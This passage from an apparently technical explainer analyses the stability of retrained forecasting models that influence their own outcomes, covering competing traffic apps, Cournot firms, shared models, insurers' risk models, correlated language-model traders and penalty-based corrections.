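| Effect on learner 2's best fit | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If one learner refits while the other keeps its model fixed, the refitted model's error falls to at most 0.4 of its previous size. If both models are one unit off and both learners refit, each error is at most 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. The eigenvalues are 1.1 and −0.3, so the spectral radius is 1.1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

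Some systems with this matrix do diverge. Suppose roads A and B run side by side and each has its own app. An extra minute of forecast delay on either road lowers the delay there by 0.4 minutes and diverts enough drivers to add 0.7 minutes on the other. If A's forecast is five minutes too high and B's is five minutes too low, one refit leaves A's 5.5 minutes too low and B's 5.5 minutes too high. The errors keep switching sign and grow by 10% with every refit.

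The instability can take time to appear. If all four effects are positive and only one model starts with an error, of size 1, the larger of the two models' errors falls to 0.7 and then 0.65 over the first two refits, but rises to 0.68 and then 0.74 over the next two. Two refits in which the error shrinks are therefore poor evidence that the system is safe.

### Why a radius above one is only a warning

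The matrix records the size of each effect but not its sign. Suppose speculators and farmers both forecast the price of a crop. Each one-unit rise in the speculators' forecast leads them to buy more, which raises the price by 0.8 units, while the same rise in the farmers' forecast leads them to plant more, which lowers it by 0.8. The two effects cancel once the forecasts agree, so retraining settles after at most two refits. Yet every entry of Γ is 0.8 and its spectral radius is 1.6. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore warn that failing their test does not by itself show that a system is unstable.

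Their test is still less strict than an earlier one by Narang and colleagues, which squares the learners' sensitivities, adds them up and takes the square root. Retraining is guaranteed to settle if the result is below one. Suppose one large app has a b of −0.9 and a small one has a b of −0.05. L and the radius are both 0.95, so the loop settles, but the older test gives 1.27 and so can't guarantee it. Both apps train on the same delays, so the older test counts the same sensitivity, about 0.90, once for each app, even though the small app hardly affects the delays. When all the apps have equal influence on one outcome, both tests give L.

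Estimating Γ is difficult because each entry describes how one learner's best fit would change if another had deployed a different model. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that a shock to the whole system could move both learners at once and look like an effect of one on the other. An operator would need independent variation, of the kind required to measure b, in its competitors' forecasts as well as its own.

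Operators can also lower the entries of Γ by adding a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. A penalty with curvature λ changes each entry in learner i's row from aᵢⱼ/γᵢ to aᵢⱼ/(γᵢ + λ). If each learner in the example set λ to a fifth of its γ, the radius would fall from 1.1 to 0.92. But the penalty generally moves the stable models too, so the forecasts could settle on values that no longer match the outcomes.

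### What the theory proves above one

When the radius exceeds one, no test that uses only Γ can guarantee stability, because full refits diverge from some starting points if every effect is positive and as large as Γ allows. Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove a limit that holds for every learning method, even if the learners pool their data. For any ε between 0 and 1, they construct a system with a radius of 1 + ε and a hidden shift of size Δ that is either positive or negative. The two possible stable points are 2Δ/ε apart, but the noise is so large that no learner can reliably tell which is real for about 1/(2ε) rounds. During those rounds, expected excess loss grows in proportion to time.

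This holds for only about five rounds at a radius of 1.1 and 50 at 1.01. The lower bound shows that noise makes the stable point hard to find when the radius is close to one, on either side. It does not show that learning gets harder once the radius passes one, because the same proof works at a radius of 1 − ε. The two possible stable points are again 2Δ/ε apart, the same noise hides which is real, and the loss is the same. The paper's guarantee of bounded loss for a radius below one avoids this problem by assuming that every refit finds the exact best fit.

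Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest slower updating to stabilise some systems above one, and they do not claim that every such system is impossible to learn.

### Chaos at a fixed learning rate

On the road, unstable swings grow until delays reach a physical limit. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows that when learners' models must stay within a bounded range, their forecasts can become chaotic instead.

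In their model, each learner lowers the outcome by its forecast times its influence, and L is the sum of the learners' influences. They suggest thinking of the learners as hedge funds and of each fund's influence as its capital. Splitting a fund in two would then leave L unchanged, while new capital would raise it.

Each learner's model is a set of weights on the input features. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. In every round, a learner updates them in three steps:

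1. It calculates how its squared error on the current data would change if each weight rose slightly.
2. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η × that slope), so weights that would reduce the error grow. The learning rate, η, controls the size of the step.
3. It rescales the weights so that they add up to one again.

With two features, and learners that start with the same model and use the same η, a single number p describes the whole system. It is the weight on the first feature, and it follows

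p(next) = p / [p + (1 − p) exp(u(p − p*))]

where p* is the stable weight and u is proportional to η(1 + L). Close to p*, the multiplier is 1 − u p*(1 − p*). This has the same form as the multiplier for partial updates, 1 − h(1 − b), with L in place of −b. If L is large, doubling it therefore roughly halves the largest safe learning rate.

In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, p* is 0.7 and u is 20η(1 + L). At L = 14, p* is stable only if η is below about 0.032, but Piliouras and Yu set η to 0.05. Starting from p = 0.2, the formula gives successive values of 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96, and p never settles. The irregular swings continued when the learners estimated the slopes from noisy samples.

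The paper proves that, under some technical conditions, retraining converges for any fixed set of influences if the learning rates are small enough. It also proves that for any fixed learning rate, however small, the two-feature system becomes chaotic once L is large enough, provided the two features are not too strongly correlated. Under the definition of chaos used here, due to Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close together and then moving apart again.

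To prove this, Piliouras and Yu find a path that rises on its first step but is below its starting point after the third. For a continuous map in one dimension, such a path implies a cycle of length three, and Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that this implies chaos. The argument requires L to be large, but one very influential learner is enough. It doesn't show that most starting points lead to chaotic paths, and it covers only learners that start with identical models.

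Still, the result points to a risk that a fund would not notice from its own settings. A learning rate that was safe when the market was small can become unsafe as other funds add capital, even if no fund changes its algorithm.

Farina and Perdomo show that a weaker kind of stability is possible with any number of learners, however strongly their models influence the outcome. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, a random mixture of all their past deployments is approximately stable. Algorithms with a fixed learning rate generally aren't no-regret. All the learners would also have to draw their models from the same past round, so the guarantee would not hold for competing firms that each drew from their own history.

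### Competing bond dealers

Nagarajan and Ashok tested the effect of competition in their simulated bond market by letting several dealers face one shared pool of informed clients. Their formula multiplies the single-dealer multiplier, −m, by an effective number of dealers:

1 + κ(N − 1)

N is the number of dealers, and κ measures how strongly one dealer's spread affects the informed trade that the others face, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as strongly as it affects the informed trade that dealer faces). The test used κ = 1, so the formula predicted that two dealers would double the multiplier and three would triple it.

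| Dealers | Predicted size of the multiplier | Measured size | Measured amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (baseline) | 0.786 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.571 | 1.369 | 1.74 times |
| 3 | 2.357 | 2.480 | 3.16 times |

Each dealer would be stable alone, so a regulator who checked them separately would have approved them all, but two together already exceed the limit of one. Differences between the dealers' spreads almost vanished after one refit, as they do between apps on a shared road, so the instability came from all the dealers widening and narrowing their spreads together.

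The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures. All the measurements come from one random seed, and both multi-dealer values lie beyond the stability limit, where the same test gave erratic readings for a single dealer. We can't tell from one seed whether the shortfall with two dealers and the excess with three are real.

The result also depends on how the dealers affect one another. Nagarajan and Ashok describe informed trade as moving to the other dealers when one dealer widens its spread, but their formula requires a wider spread at one dealer to reduce the informed trade all of them face. If clients moved to a rival instead, the rival would see more informed trade and widen its own spread. Two dealers would then affect each other as the apps on roads A and B do, and the growing swings would be in the difference between their spreads.

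When the links between dealers are weaker, the market can remain stable with more dealers. At κ = 0.2 and the same m of 0.786, the formula gives a multiplier with a magnitude of 0.94 for two dealers, which is stable, and 1.10 for three, which is not. These calculations assume that each new dealer adds its own influence. Dividing one dealer's clients among several dealers may have a different effect.

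### Refitting together or in turn

Refitting at the same time is the worst case for the two apps on the shared road. Suppose they take turns instead, and each refits fully to the delay recorded since the other's last release. Both start by forecasting 25 minutes, and the actual delay is 13. The first app refits to 13, and the delay rises to 21.4. The second refits to 21.4, and the delay rises to 23.9. As they keep taking turns, the delay moves to 16.3, 19.9 and 22.7 minutes, and gradually settles at 20.

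Taking turns works because the apps' forecasts now come from different moments. With N equal apps refitting in a fixed order, the forecasts on display are always the last N recorded delays, so

y(next) = a − L × (the average of the last N delays)

This is the recursion for a single app with a training window of N deployments, which settles when b is between −N and 1. Self-negating feedback is therefore stable for a total influence below N if the apps take turns refitting, but only below 1 if they all refit together. When they take turns, each app's own b only has to be above −1, so apps with self-negating feedback that are stable alone stay stable together.

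Partial coordination still gives some protection. If ten equal apps form two groups of five and the groups refit alternately, each group acts as one app, and the limit on L is 2. Staggered release dates are of limited use, however, if all the operators train on the same old records. If each of two apps trains on delays from before its rival's latest release, the limit drops from 2 to about 1.24, and the apps with a b of −0.7 each would be unstable again.

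When feedback is self-fulfilling, the sum of the apps' b values must be below one, regardless of the order in which the apps are refit. The same limit applies to b for a single app, whatever its training window.

### Theocharis and the fourth firm

Economists found the same problem in a model of firms that choose how much to produce. In *On the Stability of the Cournot Solution on the Oligopoly Problem* (1960), Theocharis assumed that all firms choose their output simultaneously, each picking the amount that would be most profitable if its rivals repeated their last output. Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz note in *The Cournot–Theocharis problem reconsidered* (2008) that Palander had made the argument in 1939.

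With linear demand and constant marginal costs, each extra unit that rivals produce lowers a firm's best output by half a unit. If all N firms start one unit above equilibrium, each responds to N − 1 extra units, so the multiplier is

−(N − 1) / 2

Two firms settle, three swing forever without growing or shrinking, and four or more swing ever more widely.

The formula has N − 1 rather than N because a firm allows for the effect of its own output on the price and reacts only to its rivals, whereas a traffic app that refits in the ordinary way also reacts to the effects of its own last forecast. Accounting for one's own influence therefore doesn't make a market stable if enough competitors respond at the same time.

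If the firms adjust one at a time, their outputs converge however many firms there are, because each move raises a single function of all the outputs, and that function has only one peak. Economists soon objected that Theocharis's result depended heavily on his adjustment rule.

Laboratory evidence supports that objection for human decision-makers. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot process*, ran markets with four firms, where simultaneous best replies should have led to growing swings. They found no such instability, and the results did not differ from those in a market where inertia should have produced convergence. The participants evidently did not follow the best-reply rule. An automated refit follows its rule exactly, so the experiment is weak evidence that retrained models would be equally stable.

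### When only some operators update cautiously

Competitors may be unable to agree on a timetable, and they may use different update rules. Suppose all the apps on a road update at the same time, but app i moves only a fraction hᵢ of the way to the latest delay. If every bᵢ is negative, the loop settles exactly when the sum of

|bᵢ| hᵢ / (2 − hᵢ)

over all the apps is below one. An app that refits fully contributes the whole size of its b, while one that makes half updates contributes a third of it and one that makes quarter updates a seventh.

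For the two apps with a b of −0.7 each, the sum is 1.4 when both refit fully. If only one switches to half updates, the figure falls to 0.93 and the loop settles, so one operator can stabilise both apps' forecasts by updating more cautiously.

*Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) reports that a new competitor can make a market more stable when firms use different decision rules. The same can happen with apps on the road. Suppose a single app with a b of −1.2 refits fully and is unstable. If half of its influence passes to a new app that makes half updates, the sum falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and the loop settles.

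However, one operator's caution is not always enough. If three apps each have a b of −0.7 and two of them refit fully, those two together contribute 1.4, so the third cannot stabilise the road by taking smaller steps or even by freezing its forecast.

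## Sharing one model across decision-makers

Firms that forecast the same thing often buy a model from a common supplier instead of building their own. This sometimes concentrates risk. But if several apps already refit fully to the delays on one road, their models become identical after the first refit, so replacing them with a single shared model changes nothing from then on.

### Why sharing can make no difference

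A full refit depends on the training data, the class of models the operator allows and the loss it minimises. It does not depend on how much influence the operator has. In Piliouras and Yu's model of competing funds, one formula gives the slope of every fund's loss. If fund i deploys the model θᵢ and has influence λᵢ, the slope of any fund's average squared error at a candidate model θ′ is

2A(θ′ + λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) − 2c

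The matrix A describes how the input features vary together, and c describes how they relate to the part of the outcome that no fund influences. The sum covers all deployed models, so it is the same for every fund. A fund with 90% of the capital and a fund with 1% have the same slope at every candidate model, and therefore the same best fit.

After N apps with a total influence of L are all fully refit once at the same time, they behave like one app with an influence of L. Mahrous and Di Pietro's reflexivity matrix gives the same limit in both cases.

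The equivalence requires the same data, the same class of models, the same schedule and a single best fit. Two neural networks trained on identical data from different random starting points may make different forecasts. Partial updates also delay agreement. If every app moves a fraction h of the way to the best fit each round, the disagreement between any two apps is multiplied by 1 − h each round. The influence-weighted average of the apps' forecasts follows exactly the path a shared model would have taken.

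Sharing doesn't protect against chaos either, because Piliouras and Yu's proof applies to learners with identical models.

For a single outcome, then, sharing matters only if the separate models would have differed in their timing, data or errors.

### Sharing and the timing of refits

Suppose N apps have equal influence on one road and the feedback is self-negating. If they share a model and the supplier refits it fully, the multiplier is −L, so the loop settles only if L is below 1. If they keep separate models and refit in turn, L only has to be below N, as the previous section showed.

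The supplier could instead move the shared model 1/N of the way to the latest delay in each round. The partial-update formula then gives a multiplier of

1 − (1 + L)/N

which stays above −1 as long as L is below 2N − 1. The table shows the value that L must stay below in each case.

| Number of apps (N) | Shared model, full refits | Separate models, full refits in turn | Shared model, moving 1/N of the way each round |
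|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 19 |

If the two apps each have a b of −0.7, L is 1.4 and the stable point is 20 minutes. Full refits of a shared model produce the same growing swings as refitting the separate models at the same time. With half updates, the shared model's forecast goes from 25 minutes to 19 and then 20.2. Refitting the separate models in turn also works, but it takes about 13 refits to shrink an error to a tenth of its size, compared with two half updates of the shared model.

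The shared model has the wider limit because it always corrects the current forecast. When apps take turns, drivers keep responding to the other N − 1 forecasts, which are up to N − 1 rounds old.

The small step provides the stability here, and separate operators could achieve the same limit if they all moved 1/N of the way at the same time. Sharing a model lets one supplier choose the step size for everyone, including a step that is too large. Suppose three apps, each with a b of −0.7, have been refitting in turn, which is safe because their total influence of 2.1 is below 3. If all three switch to a supplier that refits fully, the multiplier becomes −2.1 and the swings grow. Releasing new versions less often would not help, but moving a third of the way each round would reduce the multiplier to about −0.03.

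When feedback is self-fulfilling, the combined b must stay below one in all three arrangements, and small steps only slow the correction of errors.

### Independent errors and common flaws

Apps that collect their own trip records get slightly different estimates of the same delay. Suppose four equal apps have a total influence of 0.8 and their feedback is self-negating. Suppose also that each app's estimate has an independent sampling error with a standard deviation of two minutes. Drivers' behaviour depends on the average of the four forecasts, and the error in that average has a quarter of the variance of one app's error.

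A shared model trained on one app's records loses this benefit. One trained on all four apps' records keeps it, because four times as much data also reduces the variance to a quarter. The supplier could also fit four models separately and publish their average. These are the long-run variances, leaving out everything except sampling error:

| Arrangement | Variance of the delay | Variance of each app's forecast |
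|---|---|---|
| Four separate models, each with its own data | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| One shared model, one app's data | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| One shared model, pooled data | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| One shared average of four separate models | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Pooling the data leaves the road exactly as steady as it was with separate models, but users get better forecasts.

Mistakes in the model itself are different, since more data doesn't remove them. Suppose a programming error adds c minutes to the forecast at every refit, in apps that account for a share w of the total influence. If b now stands for the combined feedback of all the apps, the average delay eventually changes by

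w × b c / (1 − b)

The weight w is 1 if all the apps use the faulty model and ¼ if only one of four equal apps does, which makes the damage a quarter as large. The effect also depends on the sign of b. With a combined b of −0.8, a one-minute fault in a shared model shortens the delay by about 0.4 minutes. In a self-fulfilling case with a b of 0.8, the same fault raises the outcome by four units, because every refit treats the inflated outcome as new evidence.

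Separate models don't reduce the average damage from such faults. If each model has a 5% chance of a fault, four apps that share a model face a 5% chance of the full damage. With separate models, the chance of at least one fault is about 19%, but each fault does a quarter of the damage, so the expected total is the same. Separate models mainly prevent large failures, which is valuable if the harm grows faster than the size of the error, as it does when losses can bankrupt a firm. However, a supplier with more data and testers may be less likely to make the mistake.

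Averaging several separately built models into one shared forecast gives each app a more accurate forecast, and a fault in one model affects that forecast only in proportion to the model's weight.

Even separately built models can make the same mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for what averaging can achieve. If every model's error has variance s² and the average correlation between two models' errors is r, the variance of the average error is

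(1 − r) s² / N + r s²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of models grows. If r is 0.5 for the four separate apps, the variance of the delay rises from 1.8 to 4.4. Adding more apps could not reduce it below about 3.6.

### One forecast for two cities

So far all the decision-makers have influenced one outcome. A supplier may also use one forecast for outcomes that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose an events app publishes a single attendance forecast for weekly street markets in two cities. In the first city, people take a high forecast as a sign that the market is worth visiting, so b is 0.5. In the second, people avoid crowds, and b is −1.5:

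y₁ = 600 + 0.5 f

y₂ = 5,400 − 1.5 f

If each city supplies half of the records, a full refit sets the next forecast to the average attendance:

f(next) = 3,000 − 0.5 f

The multiplier is the average of the two values of b. If the second city had its own forecast, its swings would grow, but the pooled forecast settles at 2,000 visitors. Starting from 2,400, it goes to 1,800, 2,100 and then 1,950.

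Pooling can also spread instability. Suppose people in the second city react more strongly, with a b of −4, and y₂ is 10,400 − 4f. The average b is now −1.75. A pooled forecast that starts at 2,100 goes to 1,825, then 2,306, then 1,464. Attendance in the first city would have settled if that city had its own forecast, but it now swings from 1,650 to 1,513, 1,753 and 1,332.

The average weights each city's value by its share of the records. If the values are 0.5 and −1.5, the pooled loop stops settling once the second city supplies three quarters of the records. If they are 0.5 and −4, it stops settling once that share reaches one third. An app could therefore destabilise a calm market by gaining users in another city where people react strongly.

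Pooling produces a forecast that is wrong in both cities. When the first pair of cities settles at a forecast of 2,000, the first city gets 1,600 visitors and the second gets 2,400. The average error is zero, so an operator who checked only the pooled figures would find nothing wrong. The forecast also changes attendance. The first city would get 1,200 visitors with a correct forecast of its own, but the inflated shared forecast attracts 400 more.

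An operator who notices the bias should estimate b for each city before splitting the model to correct it. Splitting would be a mistake if each city's model then received full refits, because the second city's b of −1.5 would no longer be averaged with another city's. A random experiment on the shared forecast could miss this danger, since the pooled result would be −0.5.

If the only goal is stability, separate forecasts with partial updates are usually better than pooling. Half updates give the second city a multiplier of −0.25 when its b is −1.5, and updates of one fifth make the forecast settle immediately when b is −4, without bias in either case. Pooling has an advantage over smaller steps only when a city's b is above 1, because no positive step size makes a separate loop settle there. Pooling a city whose b is 1.5 with one whose b is −1.5 gives a multiplier of zero, though both cities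 would still get biased forecasts.

Cities that share a model can still get different forecasts. If the model uses the city as an input and is flexible enough to fit each one, each city follows its own recursion, and sharing has no effect on stability. Many models instead move each city's forecast part of the way towards the overall average. In the first example, this stabilizes the second city only if the overall average gets more than 60% of the weight.

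### Insurers with the same risk model

The best-developed evidence on shared models comes from simulations and concerns errors shared by everyone who uses the same model. Companies that insure against hurricanes and earthquakes mostly buy their risk models from a few suppliers. A survey in Bermuda found that the share of insurers and reinsurers using only one supplier's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) cites these figures and tests what could happen when many firms depend on the same model.

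Their simulated insurers cover property in four regions and use a risk model to decide how much business their capital can support. Each risk model underestimates the danger in one region and overestimates it in the other three, so all the models are equally accurate. Either every firm uses the same model, or the firms divide among two, three or four. The researchers ran each setting 400 times, with the same catastrophes in all four. They counted the bankruptcy episodes in which more than 10% of firms failed:

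| Risk models in use | Capital at least twice the estimated severe loss | Capital at least equal to the estimated severe loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 22,486 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 16,137 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 12,419 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 10,323 |

When all the firms use one model, they all hold too little capital against the same region, and a catastrophe there can ruin many of them together. With four models, only about a quarter of the firms have too little capital against any one region. There were 63% fewer large bankruptcy episodes with four models than with one, though the total number of episodes hardly differed, which is consistent with the calculation for faulty apps. The market with four models also supported more insurers, about 68 on average instead of 52.

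Larger capital reserves reduced large failures even more than model diversity did. Firms that all used one model but held the larger reserve had fewer than half as many large failures as firms that split four models among them and held the smaller reserve. A regulator worried about a shared flaw could require more capital instead of, or as well as, more models. Reinsurance, through which insurers pass on part of their largest losses, made diversity somewhat less effective. Moving from one model to four cut large failures by 72% when firms had no reinsurance.

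The simulation never retrains its risk models, and their forecasts can't affect how likely a hurricane is. It also gives every model the same accuracy, which isolates the effect of diversity but leaves out the main reason to share a model, which is that the shared one may be better. The results show that a shared error can be harmful, but they don't show that four mediocre models are safer than one good one.

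### Language models that make similar mistakes

Using several suppliers protects against shared errors only if their models err differently. Ross and colleagues tested this by having seven language models from several companies make trading decisions in 64 scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then compared what was left across models.

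The leftover behaviour had a variance of 0.021 in a single model. Averaging any number of different models would reduce this to an estimated 0.010 at best, or about half. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, but whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference. The link with capability is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

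The researchers also put language-model traders into a simulated market for one asset. Each market mixed models from a single family with traders who bought and sold at random. When the traders had an accurate signal of the asset's value, a larger share of language models kept the price closer to that value, because they all corrected the same mispricing. The researchers then gave every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the signal was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

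Similar behaviour strengthens whatever the models have in common, including a correct reading of the market, so it is not harmful in itself. Each market used only one model family, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of suppliers would have resisted the false comments better.

The prices these models helped to create fed into the next round's decisions, but the models' parameters stayed fixed. The results therefore can't show whether retraining would make different suppliers' models more alike, although the equivalence result suggests that it could if the models trained fully on the same market data.

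Ross and colleagues point out that each firm has a reason to choose the most capable model available, even if the market as a whole would be safer with more variety. Competition alone may therefore not produce enough variety to limit a shared failure.

### Shared models or shared selling rules

Two wealth managers can use different models and still sell at the same moment if they follow the same rule for cutting risk. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) separates the effect of sharing a model from the effect of sharing a rule in a simulation of automated wealth management. Software agents invest many clients' money in 20 large US companies, using views from a few model providers. Many of the agents also follow automatic rules, such as selling when volatility rises above a target or when a client's losses pass a limit.

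In the main test, these agents manage 5% of the market, and the largest provider serves 80.5% of clients, its measured share of worldwide chatbot use. Kohli, following Ross and colleagues, assumes that about half of the variation in a model's views is common to all providers. The clients' views then vary together as if there were only about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Even if every provider had only a tiny share, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to about 3.5.

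Kohli measures market-wide selling by the size of the worst 1% of five-day price falls that the agents cause. These are the changes in that measure for each remedy, with 95% margins:

| Change to the system | Effect on severe market-wide selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% (±5) |
| Carrying out each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Giving clients different volatility targets, loss limits and risk-model memories | −52% (±6) |
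| Slower trades, varied rules and a cap on the agents' trading when it surges | −63% (±4) |

Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones had no detectable effect. The agents' opinions mostly moved money between companies' shares, while the automatic rules, which stayed in place when the models changed, moved it out of shares altogether.

The best way to keep the agents from selling at the same time depended on the rule they followed. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings reduced severe selling by 65%, compared with only 19% for slower trading. When every agent had a loss limit, slower trading reduced severe selling by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach their loss limits at different times, whereas volatility rises for everyone at once.

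Staggering decisions across clients also seems to help. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Severe selling was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with the continuously active agents. The traditional adviser also ignored sudden market movements and traded less often, so staggering explains only part of the difference.

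Concentration did matter when one provider made a mistake. Kohli made one provider's market forecasts too pessimistic for five days. Prices then fell by 105 basis points (hundredths of a percent) when the provider served 80% of clients, 67 when it served 40% and 19 when it served 10%. In the road example, the damage from a fault is proportional to the faulty model's share of influence, but here it grows more slowly because extra selling has a diminishing effect on price. When every provider received the same false signal, prices fell by about the same amount under both levels of concentration, at 122 and 128 basis points.

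The tests give little support to Kohli's conclusion that using more providers would also reduce crowding into individual companies. Using ten equal providers changed the measures of crowding by 5% or less. The only change that exceeded its margin of error was a 5% fall (±3) in one measure among clients whose agents traded on strong views. Giving more weight to each client's circumstances reduced that measure more, by 15% among the same clients.

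Kohli's simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not retrained, but they estimate volatility from prices that their own trading has moved. This feedback loop makes the simulation's findings about timing more relevant to retrained models than the insurance results are. However, Kohli had no data on how real agents of this kind trade, and assumed the share of the market they manage.

### What financial authorities have concluded

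The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, warns in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that a flaw in a widely used model or data library could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. It also warns that similar trading models could lead firms to hold similar positions and sell together in a crisis. The committee saw possible benefits too, since AI could improve firms' risk management, and more personalised investments could make their positions less alike. It mentions models that update as new data arrive, but mainly as a difficulty for the firms managing them.

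A year later, the Bank still saw this mostly as a future problem. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks could rise quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank was working with other countries on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would start to herd. In June, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reported her view that agents reacting in unison might require new regulation.

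By November the Bank's concern had grown. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that common technologies and providers are connecting the financial system more deeply, and that recent incidents show how hard it is to control groups of interacting agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. This concern is closer to Kohli's problem of common reactions than to the older one about a single faulty supplier.

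The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, has paid particular attention to suppliers. FSB (2025) describes indicators of how much financial institutions depend on a few providers and how easily they could replace them, but it also says that limited data make both this dependence and market correlations hard to monitor. In June 2026, an FSB consultation proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions, including attention to concentration in the AI supply chain, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). In August, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, named cyber attacks as the most immediate concern about advanced AI and called for resilience among common service providers (FSB, 2026).

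Counting suppliers is a reasonable way to assess how much damage one faulty or unavailable model could do. The count is a poor guide to stability under retraining, because ten suppliers that refit fully to the same outcomes on the same day behave like one supplier. To assess the risk of instability, an authority would also need to know when firms refit, how far each update moves the model and which outcomes they train on.

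### When to share a model

| Situation | Effect of sharing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome, with the same data, model class and schedule, and full refits | No difference after the first refit | The separate models would be identical anyway. |
| Operators have been refitting in turn, and the shared model gets full refits | Harmful if feedback is self-negating and L is 1 or more | The limit on L falls from N to 1. |
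| The shared model moves 1/N of the way each round, and feedback is self-negating | Helpful if the operators would otherwise refit fully | The limit on L rises to 2N − 1. |
| Each operator has a small data sample, and the shared model uses all of them | Helpful for each forecast, with no change in the stability of the outcome | Pooled data match the benefit of averaging independent errors. |
| The shared model uses one operator's sample | Harmful | Independent errors no longer cancel. |
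| Any one model could contain a serious flaw | Harmful if large failures are especially costly, unless the shared model is much less likely to be flawed | The flaw acts with the full weight of all the operators. |
| All the separate models would have the same flaw | No difference | The operators already make the same mistake. |
| Separate outcomes, with a model flexible enough to fit each one | No difference to stability | Each outcome keeps its own b. |
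| Separate outcomes with one pooled forecast | Steadies some outcomes and can destabilise others, usually with a bias in each | The multiplier is the average b, weighted by each outcome's share of the data. |
| Firms follow the same automatic selling rules | Little difference to market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation | The rules, not the models, make the firms sell together. |

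## Correcting for the model's own influence

Schedules, training windows and shared models don't change the target of a refit, which is still the best fit to the recorded outcomes. When b is above 1, that target is further from the stable point than the current forecast is, so no step towards it can help. The operator can instead change the target, either by withholding forecasts or by including the model's effect on outcomes in the training.

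### A penalty on large forecasts

Hardt adds a penalty of d f² to the squared error of each forecast f. Statisticians call this regularisation and normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it weakens the feedback. The forecast with the lowest penalised error is the average outcome divided by 1 + d, so on the road

f(next) = (a + b f) / (1 + d)

The multiplier becomes b / (1 + d), so the loop converges if |b| is less than 1 + d. The forecast then settles at a / (1 + d − b).

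On the road with b = −3 and a = 80, each full refit triples the error. Setting d = 2.5 changes the multiplier from −3 to −0.86, so a forecast that starts at 25 minutes goes to 1.4, 21.6 and 4.3, and eventually settles at 12.3. But the stable point, where the forecast matches the delay, is 20 minutes, and a forecast of 12.3 leads to a delay of 43. Once the forecast settles, the outcome is always (1 + d) times the forecast, or 3.5 times in this example.

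An operator who knows b can remove this bias:

stable point = resting forecast × (1 + d − b) / (1 − b)

Here that is 12.3 × 6.5 / 4, or 20 minutes. The two-refit method for measuring b still works if the operator multiplies the ratio of the changes by 1 + d, which here gives −0.857 × 3.5 = −3. The operator can then deploy a forecast of 20 minutes, but has to keep it fixed, because another penalised refit would lower it to 5.7 minutes and each unpenalised refit would triple any remaining error.

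For self-negating feedback, penalising the change since the last version works better than penalising the size of the forecast. The refit is then a partial update with h = 1/(1 + d). At d = 2.5 its multiplier is −0.14, and the forecast settles at 20 minutes without any correction.

The penalty on size is more useful when b is above 1, where partial updates can't settle the loop. With b = 1.2 and d = 0.5, the video that visitors would watch for four minutes without promotion settles at a forecast of 13.3 minutes and an actual watch time of 20. The correction formula would return an impossible stable point of −20 minutes. Although the penalized forecast is too low, the ranking can still be useful, because a six-minute video with the same b and d settles at a forecast of 20 minutes and stays ahead of the four-minute one. Hardt suggests setting d to 2b, which keeps the multiplier below one half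 for any positive b.

The ranking becomes unreliable if b differs between videos. With the same penalty, the forecast for a five-minute video with a b of 0.5 settles at five minutes, far below the forecast for the four-minute video, which responds more strongly to promotion.

The penalty that stabilises a loop may not make the model most accurate. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) shows that with unlimited data, the best penalty can be negative if the model's influence already weakens the effect of some feature. A negative penalty can also help on the road with b = −0.8 where higher forecasts make delays more predictable. Setting d to about −0.08 moves the resting forecast from 20 minutes to the optimal 20.93.

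### Keeping the ranking and discarding the scale

A platform that only needs to rank its videos can normalise their scores instead. After each refit, it divides every score by the same number so that the squares of the scores add up to one.

Suppose visitors would watch two short clips for 0.6 and 0.8 minutes without promotion, and b is 9. The platform starts with the wrong order, scoring the clips 0.8 and 0.6. Promotion raises the watch times to 7.8 and 6.2 minutes, so every ordinary refit keeps the wrong order, and the scores grow about ninefold each time. Normalisation turns 7.8 and 6.2 into 0.78 and 0.62, which are slightly closer together than the starting scores. With repeated normalisation, the second clip takes the lead at the seventh refit, and the scores approach 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty of d = 18 instead corrects the order at the fourth refit.

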